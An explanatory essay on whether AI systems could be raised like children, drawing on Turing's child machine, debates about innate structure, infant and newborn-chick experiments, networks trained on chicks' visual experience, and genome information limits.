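# Can an AI system be raised like a child? Innate structure, evolution and developmental learning

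## Turing's child machine and the terms of the question

A child machine is a computer that starts with few abilities and acquires the rest through teaching and experience, as a human child does. The British mathematician Alan Turing worked on the idea in the late 1940s. His best-known account of it is in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which also introduced the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. Psychologists and AI researchers have returned to the idea many times since, partly because children are the only existing proof that a learner can get from helplessness to general human ability. But evolution may have given children much of what they need in order to learn. If so, a machine that starts with less may turn out very differently, even with the same upbringing.

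### The proposal of 1950

The proposal grew out of a labour estimate. Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to play the imitation game would need no more than about a billion binary digits, and he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people would need fifty years, provided they discarded nothing. Looking for a quicker method, he asked how an adult mind reaches its present state, and he named three contributors, which were its initial state at birth, its education, and its experience other than education. A program for the initial state might be far shorter than one for the adult mind, and teaching could supply the rest.

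Turing's hope that a child machine would be easy to program depended on a guess about infants. He compared the child's brain to a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". He gave no evidence for this comparison and introduced it with the word "presumably". He also assumed that teaching the machine would take about as much work as teaching a human child.

Turing did not expect the first attempt to succeed. The experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then try another. In his comparison with evolution, the machine's structure corresponds to hereditary material, changes in that structure to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. In present-day terms, he described a slow outer loop that searches over starting states and an inner loop in which each machine learns. He thought his outer loop would run faster than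 nature's because an experimenter who traces the cause of a weakness can choose a mutation to fix it, while evolution relies on random mutations.

Turing's comparison of the experimenter's search to evolution fits a little awkwardly with his comparison of the child's brain to a notebook. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to work on nervous systems. If that time went into producing a rich starting state, the experimenter also has a great deal to find, and clever judgement may not shorten the search enough. Turing's hope for a short search therefore depends on his hope that the notebook is nearly blank.

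Turing defined reward and punishment by their effects, without assuming that the machine feels anything. A punishment signal makes the events just before it less likely to recur, and a reward signal makes them more likely. He also pointed out that a pupil who learns only from these signals can receive no more bits of information than the number of signals the teacher gives, since a plain yes or no conveys at most one bit. His example was "Casabianca", a poem that British schoolchildren used to learn by heart. He imagined a pupil having to discover the text through yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". The first line has 27 letters, so if all 26 letters of the alphabet were equally likely in each place, the pupil would need about 127 answers to discover that line alone.

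Turing therefore wanted additional, "unemotional" channels for the teacher to give orders in a language. He cited Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, as evidence that education can proceed wherever teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions by some means. He wrote that rewards and punishments can "at best be a part of the teaching process". A recent preprint, *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026), misreads him as holding that education means rewards and punishments only.

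He also left open how much to build in. The child machine could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference. In the second design, the machine stores propositions of different standing, such as established facts, conjectures and statements on someone's authority, and it acts on a command as soon as it classes that command as well established. If the teacher tells it to do its homework, the machine records that the teacher said so, combines this with a stored proposition that everything the teacher says is true, derives the command, and starts on the homework. Writers who cite Turing for the blank slate tend to overlook this design, which has a great deal built in from the start.

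### The unorganised machine

Turing had already tried to educate a machine. In *Child machines*, Diane Proudfoot describes the "unorganised machines" of his 1948 report, which he imagined as standard components connected largely at random. One kind was a network of simple neuron-like units. Turing thought that genes of no great complexity could produce such a network, and he claimed that training could organise a large enough network of a modified type into a universal machine, one that can carry out any computation for which it has instructions. He conjectured that the infant's cortex is also an unorganised machine, and that upbringing organises it.

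The kind of machine Turing actually taught, which he called a P-type, was a computer with an incomplete program. The machine fills the gaps with tentative instructions, a "pain" signal cancels them, and a "pleasure" signal makes them permanent. Turing had no suitable computer, so he used "paper machines", people who followed the rules with pencil and paper. The outcome disappointed him because the machine learned so slowly that it needed a great deal of teaching, and he judged his method too unlike the way people teach children. He thought he could probably organise a P-type into a universal machine, but not easily unless he added a systematic external memory, which would make the machine less unorganised. So an early attempt to teach a nearly blank machine left Turing considering more built-in structure. But it was one small experiment with 1940s means, and it can't settle what a bigger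 blank machine would do.

Others soon took up the idea. In 1951 Anthony Oettinger ran a program at Cambridge that simulated a child on a shopping trip and learned which shop stocked what. Donald Michie, who had discussed child machines with Turing at Bletchley Park during the war, built a noughts-and-crosses machine in the 1960s that improved with training. According to Proudfoot, though, AI researchers largely ignored this approach for many years, and Michie later complained that those working on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's knowledge of one area, neglected it. Gopnik (2019), in *A Separate Kind of Intelligence*, credits the explosion of machine learning with reviving interest in the child passage, which quite different projects now cite. *Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (2026) opens with the passage and draws from it the aim of building a system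 that constructs explanatory theories. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, use it to support "model raising", a proposal that a language model should acquire values alongside its knowledge from the beginning of training.

### Two claims in one phrase

The idea of raising an AI system like a child combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other. The first, about training, is that a developmental course (early play, teaching by others, easy things before hard ones, abilities that build on each other) is a good route to general ability. The second, about the learner, is that a simple starting state is enough for such a course to work.

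Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, argues for the course. She describes childhood as "evolution's way of doing simulated annealing". Simulated annealing is a search method that begins with large random jumps and gradually settles near good solutions. On this view, a four-year-old's noise and impulsiveness are the broad early phase of a search, and adult focus is the narrow late phase. She cites comparisons between species, which show that long immaturity, few offspring and heavy parental investment go together with greater reliance on learning in primates, marsupials, birds and even butterflies. This is good evidence that childhood and intelligence are linked in animals, but weaker evidence about machines, because an animal has to learn while it grows a body and stays alive, and a correlation across species can't show which part of childhood is responsible.

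None of that requires a blank notebook, and some of the strongest advocates of raising machines like children reject the idea outright. In a talk that MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences reported in 2025, the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum called a machine that starts like a baby and learns like a child AI's oldest dream, tracing it to Turing. But he also said that humans are "intelligent from the start", and the machines he wants to build would begin with basic models of the world. His colleague Jacob Andreas credits evolution with the "magical state" from which an infant begins to learn, and thinks this state has very little to do with language.

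Developers of large language models typically start from random weights in a general-purpose architecture, so the starting state is fairly simple. The training is nothing like a childhood, because the models receive text in largely shuffled order and vastly more of it than any child hears. Their successes help show how far a simple start can go with enormous amounts of data. They don't show that a simple start would be enough with a child's data, and they provide little evidence about whether a childlike order of lessons would help. It would also be hard to explain why a machine learned poorly from something like an infancy, since the lessons may have been wrong or the machine may have lacked something an infant has.

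### Why no learner starts blank

The starting state can be simple, but it can't be empty. Suppose a learner must work out which objects are edible from three yes-or-no features: red, round and soft. There are 2³ = 8 kinds of object, and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for sorting them into edible and inedible. If the learner is given the right answer for five of the kinds, eight rules still fit, one for each way of filling in the three missing answers. For each unseen kind, four of those rules make the object edible and four make it inedible. A learner with no initial preference among rules can therefore remember the five answers but has no grounds for guessing the other three.

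An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the same data equally well. Gordon and desJardins (1995) quote Tom Mitchell's earlier definition, "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the examples. The term does not imply a fault, because a learner without a bias could only memorise its examples.

Two learners can agree on every example they have seen and still disagree about a new one. Suppose learners A and B both see input 1 paired with output 2, input 2 with 4, and input 3 with 6. A fits a straight line, while B copies the output of the nearest input it has seen. Both reproduce the three points, but for input 10, A answers 20 and B answers 6. The points alone don't determine which answer is right. A is right if the outputs are the prices of different numbers of apples at two coins each, and B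 is right if they are the weekly heights of a seedling that stopped growing in its third week.

Gordon and desJardins divide biases into representational and procedural ones, and the example can show the difference. A's bias is representational, because A cannot express anything except straight lines. Imagine a learner C that can express polynomials of every degree but tries the lowest degree first. C could have chosen a wild curve through the three points, and it also answers 20, because of the order in which it searches. (Here "representational" concerns what a learner can express. The same word does a different job in the debate about innateness below.)

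Convolution, long the standard design for image recognition, is a bias of this kind built into a neural network. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, contains 3,072 numbers. If the network's first layer computes 64 features at each of the 1,024 pixel positions, it has 65,536 output units. In a fully connected layer, every unit has its own adjustable weight for every input number, plus one adjustable constant. A convolutional layer with 3-by-3 filters imposes two restrictions. Each unit receives only the 27 numbers in the 3-by-3 patch around its position (with zeros beyond the image's edge), and all units that compute the same feature share one set of weights.

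| First layer | Inputs to each unit | Adjustable parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all 3,072 numbers | 201,392,128 |
| Local patches, separate weights | 27 numbers | 1,835,008 |
| Convolutional | 27 numbers, weights shared across positions | 1,792 |

Locality cuts the number of parameters by a factor of about 110, and sharing cuts it by a further factor of 1,024. The fully connected layer could in principle compute anything the convolutional layer can, with most of its weights at zero and the rest repeating. But it would have to learn from data that neighbouring pixels belong together and that an edge in one corner is the same sort of thing as an edge in another. The convolutional layer has both assumptions built in before training. It has no built-in information about cats or faces, and training still sets all 1,792 of its parameters. The assumptions can also be wrong. If the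 pixels of every image are scrambled in the same fixed way, a fully connected network learns as well as before, but a convolutional network loses its advantage.

### What "innate" can mean

Innate structure here means whatever in a learner is fixed before its own experience begins, whether wiring, learning rules, timing, drives or knowledge. Convolution is innate structure in this sense, but calling it innate knowledge seems a stretch. *Rethinking Innateness* (Elman and colleagues, 1996) proposed a vocabulary for such cases. Elman and colleagues were connectionists, researchers who model the mind with neural networks, and they distinguished three levels at which something inborn can constrain development.

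- **Representations.** The detailed pattern of connections in the cortex is specified in advance, and with it particular knowledge, of grammar for instance. The equivalent in an artificial network is a set of weights with useful values before training.
- **Architecture.** What is inborn is the type of neuron, the layering and connectivity within a region, or the way regions connect to each other and to the body. Convolution belongs here.
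- **Timing.** What is inborn is when things happen: when a region matures, for example, relative to its neighbours. A network whose parts start or stop learning on a schedule would be a rough equivalent.

Elman (1999) later summarized the resulting definition by calling an outcome innate if constraints at one or more of these levels significantly shape it, given the input that the environment normally provides. Because of the last clause, an outcome can be innate and still need experience to appear.

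Elman and colleagues argued that mechanism and content should be kept separate, because a specific result need not have an equally specific cause. In their model of a chick that imprints on an object, the outcome comes from a nonspecific bias in one part of the system working together with a general learner in another. They concluded from research on vertebrate development that genes are very unlikely to specify individual cortical connections, so that innate representations are "rarely, if ever, a tenable position". A nativist could reply that knowledge can be inborn without consisting of individually specified cortical connections, in which case evidence about wiring may not count against it.

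These distinctions also separate the two parts of Turing's metaphor. Elman and colleagues would accept something like his blank sheets, since they think that no higher-level knowledge comes ready-made, but they would not accept "rather little mechanism". They call the idea of a blank slate "doomed to failure" and hold that every network model has prior constraints of some sort. They saw a long childhood as a way to get complex behaviour from a short genetic specification, with architecture and timing guiding the process.

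The older debate between nativists and empiricists is about what a child starts with. Nativists hold that human reasoning starts from several innate systems of knowledge, each with core principles for picking out the things in its own domain. Learning enriches these principles but does not create them. Elizabeth Spelke gave the reason in a 1994 passage that Elman and colleagues quote, arguing that a child without the principles would have no way to divide experience into things to learn about. Empiricists hold that a few general-purpose learning mechanisms build this knowledge from experience, and that regularities in the input explain what looks like a special faculty for objects or grammar. They accept that newborns have senses, drives and ways of learning, but not that they have beliefs about the world.

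Both sides agree that children learn. Marcus points out in *5 myths about learning and innateness* that even Noam Chomsky's language acquisition device, the most famous nativist proposal, is a learning mechanism, which sets parameters in the child's mind based on the speech the child hears. The two sides disagree about how specialised the inborn part is, and this can be hard to judge even in an engineered system whose design is known. Convolution, for example, has been used mainly in image recognition, but its assumptions hold wherever local patterns recur across a grid, and engineers have also applied it to recorded speech.

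## What infants and newborn animals know before they learn

To judge how specialised innate structure is, psychologists need to find out what babies expect before they have had much time to learn. Four-month-olds can't answer questions, follow instructions or search under a cloth for a hidden object, so much of the evidence about infant minds comes from measuring how long babies look at one thing rather than another.

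### What a long look can show

The usual procedure begins with habituation, in which an experimenter shows a baby the same event repeatedly while an observer times how long the baby looks. For instance, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026), in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, stopped timing when a baby had looked away for two consecutive seconds, or after 30 seconds. Looking normally declines as the event becomes familiar, and once it has fallen far enough, for example to half its starting level, the experimenter changes the event. If looking recovers, the baby can tell the difference. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, the baby then sees one possible event and one impossible event. A longer look at the impossible one counts as evidence that the baby expected something else.

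*Object Permanence in Five-Month-Old Infants*, by Renée Baillargeon, Elizabeth Spelke and Stanley Wasserman (1985), is the classic example. Object permanence is the expectation that things continue to exist when they are out of sight. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget had concluded that it develops at eight or nine months, because younger infants don't search for a hidden toy. Baillargeon and her colleagues wanted a test that required no searching. Infants watched a screen swing back and forth through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, until they lost interest. The experimenters then put a box behind the screen, in its path. In both of the events that followed, the screen rose and hid the box. In the possible event, it stopped when it reached the box. In the impossible event, it continued through the full 180 degrees, as if the box had vanished. The infants looked longer at the impossible event.

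The babies had already grown bored with the full swing, while the shorter swing was new to them. A baby who cared only about new movements should therefore have looked longer at the shorter, physically possible swing. When the box stood beside the screen, out of its way, the preference for the full swing disappeared.

Susan Rivera, Ann Wakeley and Jonas Langer gave a simpler explanation in *The Drawbridge Phenomenon* (1999). They left out the habituation phase and found that infants looked longer at the full swing whether or not a box was in the way, perhaps because babies like more motion. Infants also sometimes prefer a familiar sight that they haven't finished taking in, which would favour the full swing too. A nativist can reply that neither explanation accounts for the original control, where the same motion produced no preference. *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against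 opposing evidence* (Wood, Ullman and colleagues, 2024) cites simplified reaching tasks and tracking tasks that also point to some expectation of permanence in the first few months, so Piaget's date was probably too late. But infants could still have learned to expect permanence, because by five months they have spent a long time watching objects go behind other objects.

Looking time is also hard to interpret in general, because a longer look might mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference. McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, concede that infant tasks rarely distinguish between these. They review ten years of work by ManyBabies, a consortium that repeats infant experiments in many laboratories at once. One of its studies, run across 67 laboratories, confirmed that infants prefer the high-pitched, melodic speech that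 adults use with babies, but several later studies found no effect, or the opposite of the predicted one. Larger samples also don't make the measurement of any one baby more reliable.

When infants don't look longer, the result is just as hard to interpret. In one of Woo and colleagues' experiments, a puppet behaved the same way four times and then did the opposite. Infants' average looking time rose from 9.57 to 11.10 seconds, compared with a rise from 10.21 to 10.40 seconds for a puppet that never changed, but the difference was not statistically reliable. The infants may have missed the change, or noticed it without finding it odd.

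### Core knowledge, system by system

The core knowledge hypothesis is Spelke's version of nativism. In *Core Knowledge* (2007), she and Katherine Kinzler listed inborn systems for objects, agents, number and space, and suggested a fifth for social partners. The evidence for these systems differs a good deal in age and strength.

**Objects.** Infants are thought to expect that objects hold together, move on connected paths and affect each other only by contact. This is the best-supported system, with many experiments on infants between two and five months old, but the evidence from newborns is mixed. After four-month-olds watch a rod move behind a block that hides its middle, they look longer at two short pieces than at a whole rod, as if they had seen a single rod. In early experiments newborns looked longer at the whole rod, which suggested that they had seen only the visible pieces. A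 later study using flickering motion found that newborns looked longer at the two pieces, as older infants do, so a nativist can argue that immature motion perception had hidden the ability.

**Agents.** By about six months, infants seem to register the goal of an action. After repeatedly watching a hand reach for one of two toys, they look longer when the hand reaches for the other toy than when it takes a new path to the same one. In *Action Experience Alters 3-Month-Old Infants' Perception of Others' Actions* (2005), Jessica Sommerville, Amy Woodward and Amy Needham gave three-month-olds sticky mittens that let them pick up toys. Those infants then showed sensitivity to goals, while infants without that practice did not. At least part of this ability therefore seems to depend on the infant's own experience of acting.

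**Number.** *Newborn Infants Perceive Abstract Numbers* (Izard et al., 2009) tested babies only days old. They heard sequences of syllables while looking at pictures of several shapes. When the numbers being compared were as far apart as 4 and 12, the babies looked longer at pictures with as many shapes as there were syllables. With 4 and 8, the effect was not reliable. The babies had had very little opportunity to learn, and sounds and shapes have few superficial features in common. But the samples were small, and the ability is far too coarse for counting.

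**Space.** In *A Geometric Process for Spatial Reorientation in Young Children*, Linda Hermer and Spelke (1994) hid a toy in one corner of a rectangular room and turned toddlers around until they lost their bearings. The toddlers searched the correct corner and the diagonally opposite one about equally, since the two have the same shape, and ignored a coloured wall that distinguished them. In a larger room, toddlers did use landmarks, so the geometric system can't be as isolated from other information as the first result implied. Toddlers have also had plenty of practice with rooms, so they may have learned to use a room's shape. Rat pups provide evidence from earlier in life. Zador (2019) notes in *A critique of pure learning* that their brains form a map of space the first time they explore outside the nest, using place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular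 spot.

### Helpers and hinderers

The claim about social partners has been tested the hardest. In 2007 Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed infants a puppet that tried and failed to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. When the infants could reach for either character, 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. If babies this young already judge others by how they treat third parties, the beginnings of morality may be inborn.

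Critics suggested that infants simply liked whichever character they associated with the climber's bouncing. Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, tested bouncing against a social cue and found that the preference depended on whether the climber looked towards its goal. That was a good answer to the critics, but two later studies did not find the preference for helpers. In a related experiment, 75% of nine-month-olds had chosen the character that helped a puppet trying to open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to replicate this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran a version of the hill study with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

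ManyBabies 4 then repeated the hill experiment in 37 laboratories on five continents. The team tested 1,018 infants aged 5.5 to 10.5 months and included 567 of them in the analysis. Lucca (2024) reports that 49.34% of infants in the social condition preferred the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an inanimate object, 55.85% preferred the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance or from the other. The team concluded that the preference for helpers is weaker than earlier work had suggested, develops later, or does not exist. McMillan and colleagues add that the choice of method, or even the COVID-19 pandemic, might have affected the result.

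Woo and colleagues defend the claim that infants prefer helpers. They cite a meta-analysis that still finds the preference after including studies that didn't. They also tested it with a different scene, in which a puppet drops its ball and another puppet either returns it or runs off with it. Over a video call, 22 of 24 eleven-month-olds looked longer at the helper, which received 61% of their looking. These findings are a reason to keep studying the question, but journals' bias towards positive results can skew a meta-analysis, and looking at a puppet for longer isn't the same as choosing it. Even if the result holds, the infants could have learned the preference, since they had spent most of a year among people who help them.

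### Faces at birth

Newborns provide better evidence about the starting state because they have had so little time to learn. In *Newborns' Preferential Tracking of Face-Like Stimuli*, Mark Johnson and colleagues (1991) moved simple head-shaped patterns in front of babies in their first hour or so of life. The babies turned their heads and eyes further to follow a pattern with its features arranged as a face than one with the same features scrambled.

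Johnson and John Morton explained this with two mechanisms. A crude one, probably below the cortex, turns the newborn towards anything roughly face-like, and the cortex then learns about faces from what the newborn sees. Elman and colleagues' model of imprinting in chicks has the same division of labour. Other researchers think we shouldn't assume even a crude face detector, because newborns also prefer patterns that aren't faces if more of their elements are in the upper half. A general preference for top-heavy patterns would usually be enough to turn newborns towards faces, since few other things around them are top-heavy.

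Experience builds on the bias, whatever it is. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, note that six-month-old infants can tell individual monkeys' faces apart as well as human faces, but by nine months they have lost much of their ability to tell the monkeys apart. Studies of monkeys raised without seeing any faces have had conflicting results. Zador cites work in which such monkeys preferred faces the first time they saw them. But Michael Arcaro and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing Faces Is Necessary for Face-Domain Formation*, found that monkeys raised this way had no such preference and had not developed the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces.

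### Chicks with one object in their lives

Justin Wood's laboratory has raised chicks in a room with a single object, which no one can do with a human baby. Chicks can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. They also imprint, or become attached to an object they see soon after hatching, and try to stay near it, so researchers can test recognition without training them.

*A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) describes strict control over what newly hatched chicks see. The eggs hatched in darkness, and the researchers wore night-vision goggles to move and look after the chicks in the dark. Each chick lived alone in a chamber of 66 by 42 centimetres, where two walls were display screens and a camera tracked it around the clock. The chicks ate grain because it doesn't behave like a solid object. For the first week, ten chicks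 saw one virtual object in just three views, 15 degrees apart. In the second week, one screen showed that object from many angles while the other showed an unfamiliar object in the pose the chick was used to. The chicks spent more time with their own object on 59% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. The score is modest, but the unfamiliar object often looked more like what the chicks had seen before than their own object did.

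In an earlier experiment, Wood showed 35 chicks an object that turned smoothly through 60 degrees. Wood had concluded that the newborn brain has powerful built-in mechanisms for recognising objects from any angle, because a week with one object seemed far too little experience to learn this from.

### The same upbringing for a network

Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, tested that argument by giving a vision transformer a chick's visual experience. A vision transformer is a network that cuts an image into patches and learns which patches to relate to each other. It lacks the assumptions about neighbouring pixels that are built into convolutional networks. The researchers rebuilt the chambers in a video game engine, moved a virtual camera through them, and recorded 80,000 images for each of the four environments in which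 chicks had grown up.

The program was trained without labels to give similar internal descriptions to views close together in time and different ones to other views. For each image, it computes the similarity s to every other image and converts it into a weight, e^(s/0.5). The loss, which training reduces, is the negative natural logarithm of the share of the total weight that belongs to the image's neighbours, the next two images in the sequence. Suppose there are two neighbours and eight other images. If all ten are equally similar to the image, the neighbours' share is 2/10 and the loss is 1.61. If training brings the neighbours' similarity to 1 and the others' to 0, the share rises to 0.65 and the loss falls to 0.43.

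The researchers then froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its output to tell the two test objects apart. On views the classifier had not seen, all but the smallest network matched or beat the chicks. Convolutional networks did 7.3% better still.

The same laboratory extended the comparison in 2024. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, separated the contribution of convolutional structure from that of learning by testing networks before and after training:

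| Convolutional network | Correct before training | Correct after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers | 52.5% | 77.2% |
| 10 layers | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| 34 layers | 76.1% | 80.3% |

The smallest network learned from the order of the images, and the other two learned from altered copies of single images. With 34 layers, most of the network's performance came from its structure, before any training. The four-layer network started near chance and improved mostly through learning. The models that learned from the order of images also tended to do well or badly on the same views as the chicks. Wood and his colleagues therefore withdrew his earlier conclusion. They now think the newborn brain has a generic system for learning from sequences, and that seeing one object gives a chick enough input for that system to work.

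This seriously weakens a common nativist argument that the input is too poor for a general learner. The researchers count one learning step every tenth of a second, so a newborn that sleeps half the time gets about three million images in its first week. A viewer who moves can see a single object from many different angles.

But some of the claims should be qualified. The transformer went through its 80,000 images 100 times, for eight million presentations in total, so "not more data hungry" is true of the environment but less clearly true of the amount of learning. The classifier had labels, which chicks don't get, although most of the models could still tell the objects apart in a version without them. In the 2024 experiments, the programmers also kept the camera pointed at the object as it crossed the chamber. A real chick has to direct its own attention to the object, which it does through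 imprinting, an inborn drive.

The training principle is not neutral, either. A learner that treats successive views as views of the same thing has a bias towards a world of lasting objects, even if it contains no description of an object. A nativist could fairly say that some of the innate structure has moved into the learning rule. Success on this task shows that detailed inborn knowledge of objects isn't necessary for recognising them. It doesn't show that chicks lack such knowledge, or that the same learner would acquire the other core systems. (Machines have since taken tests of intuitive physics as well, after training on children's head-camera video.)

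### Chicks in an impossible world

Findings on object permanence are harder to explain by general learning. Wood and colleagues, including Spelke, first raised eight chicks with one moving object and nothing for it to go behind. During testing, two screens rose from the virtual floor. In the easier trials, the object went behind one of them. In the harder trials, a screen moved to the centre, covered the object and carried it back to the side. The object then stayed hidden for two minutes. In the first minute, all eight chicks spent more time at the screen hiding the object in the easier trials, and seven did so in the harder ones.

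Eight more chicks then grew up with two screens. For four of them, an object that went behind one screen always came out from behind the same one. For the other four, it always came out from behind the opposite screen. Both patterns were equally predictable, and the chicks saw thousands of these events over four days. A learner that only adapts to its experience should have learned to expect the object behind the opposite screen in the second group. All four chicks in that group instead waited by the screen the object had gone behind.

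Four chicks is a small sample, though the automated tests give many trials for each bird. The chicks could also have followed the rule "go to where you last saw it", without any idea of a hidden object. The harder trials in the first experiment are evidence against this rule, because the object was last visible in the centre, but the chicks from the impossible world took only the easier kind of test. The ability also depends on some experience, since chicks that see an object jump about in plain view develop poorer object permanence. In *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features*, chicks likewise recognised objects with surfaces but failed with line drawings of them.

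### Activity before birth

An ability present at hatching may still depend on earlier learning. Long before the eyes open, neighbouring cells in the retina fire together in bursts that spread across it, without any light. Wood and colleagues point out that these retinal waves resemble objects, since each is a bounded patch that holds together and moves along a connected path. Developing brains also have a learning rule that strengthens the connection between two neurons when one fires just before the other. Together, the waves and this rule could bias a brain towards lasting, connected things before it has seen any.

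There is direct evidence that retinal waves shape vision. Xinxin Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal Waves Prime Visual Motion Detection by Simulating Future Optic Flow*, studied mice shortly before their eyes open. For a short period, the waves travel in the pattern the animal will see when it moves forward. When the researchers disrupted the direction of the waves, neurons further along the visual pathway developed abnormal responses to motion. The idea that the waves also produce object permanence is still conjecture, although engineers have begun to pretrain networks on simulated waves.

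Retinal waves are hard to classify as either innate or learned. They come from the animal's own body, so every normal member of the species receives much the same input, and they end before the animal experiences the world. An empiricist can still point out that the brain is fitting itself to data. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) draw a helpful distinction between innate learning machinery and innate content. With retinal waves, innate machinery may produce content before birth.

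### Which kind of innateness the evidence supports

Elman and colleagues distinguished three levels at which something can be innate: representations, architecture and timing. Newborns' tendency to follow face-like patterns is well established and comes closest to an inborn representation, though it may only be a preference for a few blobs arranged like facial features, or for patterns with more elements in the top half. If the tendency depends on brain areas below the cortex, it is also compatible with Elman and colleagues' view that genes don't specify individual cortical connections.

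Architecture accounts for more of the reliable findings. Zador describes place cells as an inborn scaffold on which animals learn each map. Recognising objects from new angles also fits, if a learning rule that links successive views counts as part of the architecture. Newborns' sense of number may belong here too, but larger studies need to confirm it. There is good evidence that infants are sensitive to goals by six months, but the mittens experiment makes this a poor example of an ability that needs no practice. The preference for helpers is too uncertain to support any of the three.

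The role of timing is clearest in imprinting, which has a critical period when experience has a lasting effect that it lacks later. A critical period may also explain why the chicks in the impossible world kept expecting objects to persist despite what they saw. Object permanence is well established in chicks within days of hatching and in human infants within months of birth, but the level at which it is innate is still open. A nativist can call it a representation, because it behaves like a belief that evidence doesn't change. Wood and colleagues suggest instead that retinal waves train the visual system and a critical period then closes, which would make object permanence a product of architecture and timing. One way to decide between these accounts would be to alter the waves inside the egg and test whether the chicks still look for a hidden object in the right place.

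## How much of a brain the genome can specify

Experiments on newborns can show that an ability appears early, but they rarely show how the animal inherited it. Most of what one generation passes to the next before birth goes through the genome, whose size can be measured. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argues that most animal behaviour appears too early and too reliably for learning to explain it, so it must depend on wiring that the genome specifies. But a mammal's genome is far too small to list the connections in its brain, so it must contain compact rules for generating them. He calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suggests that AI researchers impose something similar on their networks.

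### From early behaviour to inherited wiring

Zador starts from how little time young animals have to learn. One system that answers questions about pictures was trained on more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked a question every second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect that many. Children must learn in some other way, and many researchers suspect that they have a powerful method of learning from unlabelled experience. Zador accepts that they may, but doubts that this is the whole explanation, because many animals have much less time. A colt walks within hours, and a spider can hunt from birth.

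His best example is the burrowing of deer mice. Closely related species dig burrows of different length and complexity, and pups raised by a foster mother of another species still dig like their biological parents, so they can't be copying her. They might still learn by practice if they inherit only a preference for certain tunnels, but then the preference would be innate.

Evolution should also favor inborn ability. Zador imagines two species that perform equally well as adults, but one has 98% of its adult ability at birth while the other has 50% and needs a month of learning. More young of the first species should survive to breed. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, puts the idea into a formula. An animal survives each step with probability 1 − g(1 − c), where c is the share of its responses that are correct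 and g is how dangerous errors are. With g = 0.1, an animal that is right 98% of the time has a 94% chance of surviving 30 steps, compared with 21% for an animal that stays at 50%.

This advantage holds only when other things are equal, and in a changing environment they often aren't. An animal can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the local fruit grows. Zador also calls humans an outlier because they spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. Shuvaev and colleagues concede that their formula doesn't explain why mammals are helpless for so long after birth. The claim that behaviour is mostly innate is therefore strongest for insects and other short-lived animals, and weakest for humans, the species Turing wanted to imitate.

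Zador uses "wiring" to mean both which neurons connect and how strong the connections are. Retinal waves suggest that the genome can influence both by arranging for the right activity before birth, without describing the resulting connections. An inherited behaviour may therefore depend on wiring that the genome doesn't describe directly.

### Counting the bits

The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters and can carry log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so the whole genome can carry at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, or 750 megabytes.

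Zador assumes the brain has 10¹¹ neurons with 10³ synapses, or connections, each, for a total of 10¹⁴ synapses. A list of the wiring would have to identify the target of every synapse. Identifying one neuron out of 10¹¹ takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, just as identifying one out of eight takes three, so the list would be 10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits long. That is about 620,000 times the genome's 6 × 10⁹ bits. Zador describes the shortfall as at least six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million, which is slightly more than his round numbers give. Shuvaev and colleagues count only the cortex, with 10¹⁰ neurons, and arrive at five to six orders of magnitude.

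Several of these figures are uncertain, especially the number of synapses per neuron, which Zador gives only as "more than" a thousand. The list would be longer if it included the strength of each synapse, and the calculation generously assumes that every nucleotide is available for describing the brain. But neurons often connect to others nearby, and picking a target from a short list of neighbours takes fewer bits. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time affects the ratio.

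| Assumption | Length of the list in bits | Multiple of the genome's capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Zador's figures | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ | 620,000 |
| 10,000 synapses per neuron | 3.7 × 10¹⁶ | 6,200,000 |
| Each neuron connects only within its nearest 10,000 | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | 220,000 |
| Every synapse costs just one bit | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ | 17,000 |

The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures, because even at one bit per synapse the genome is thousands of times too small.

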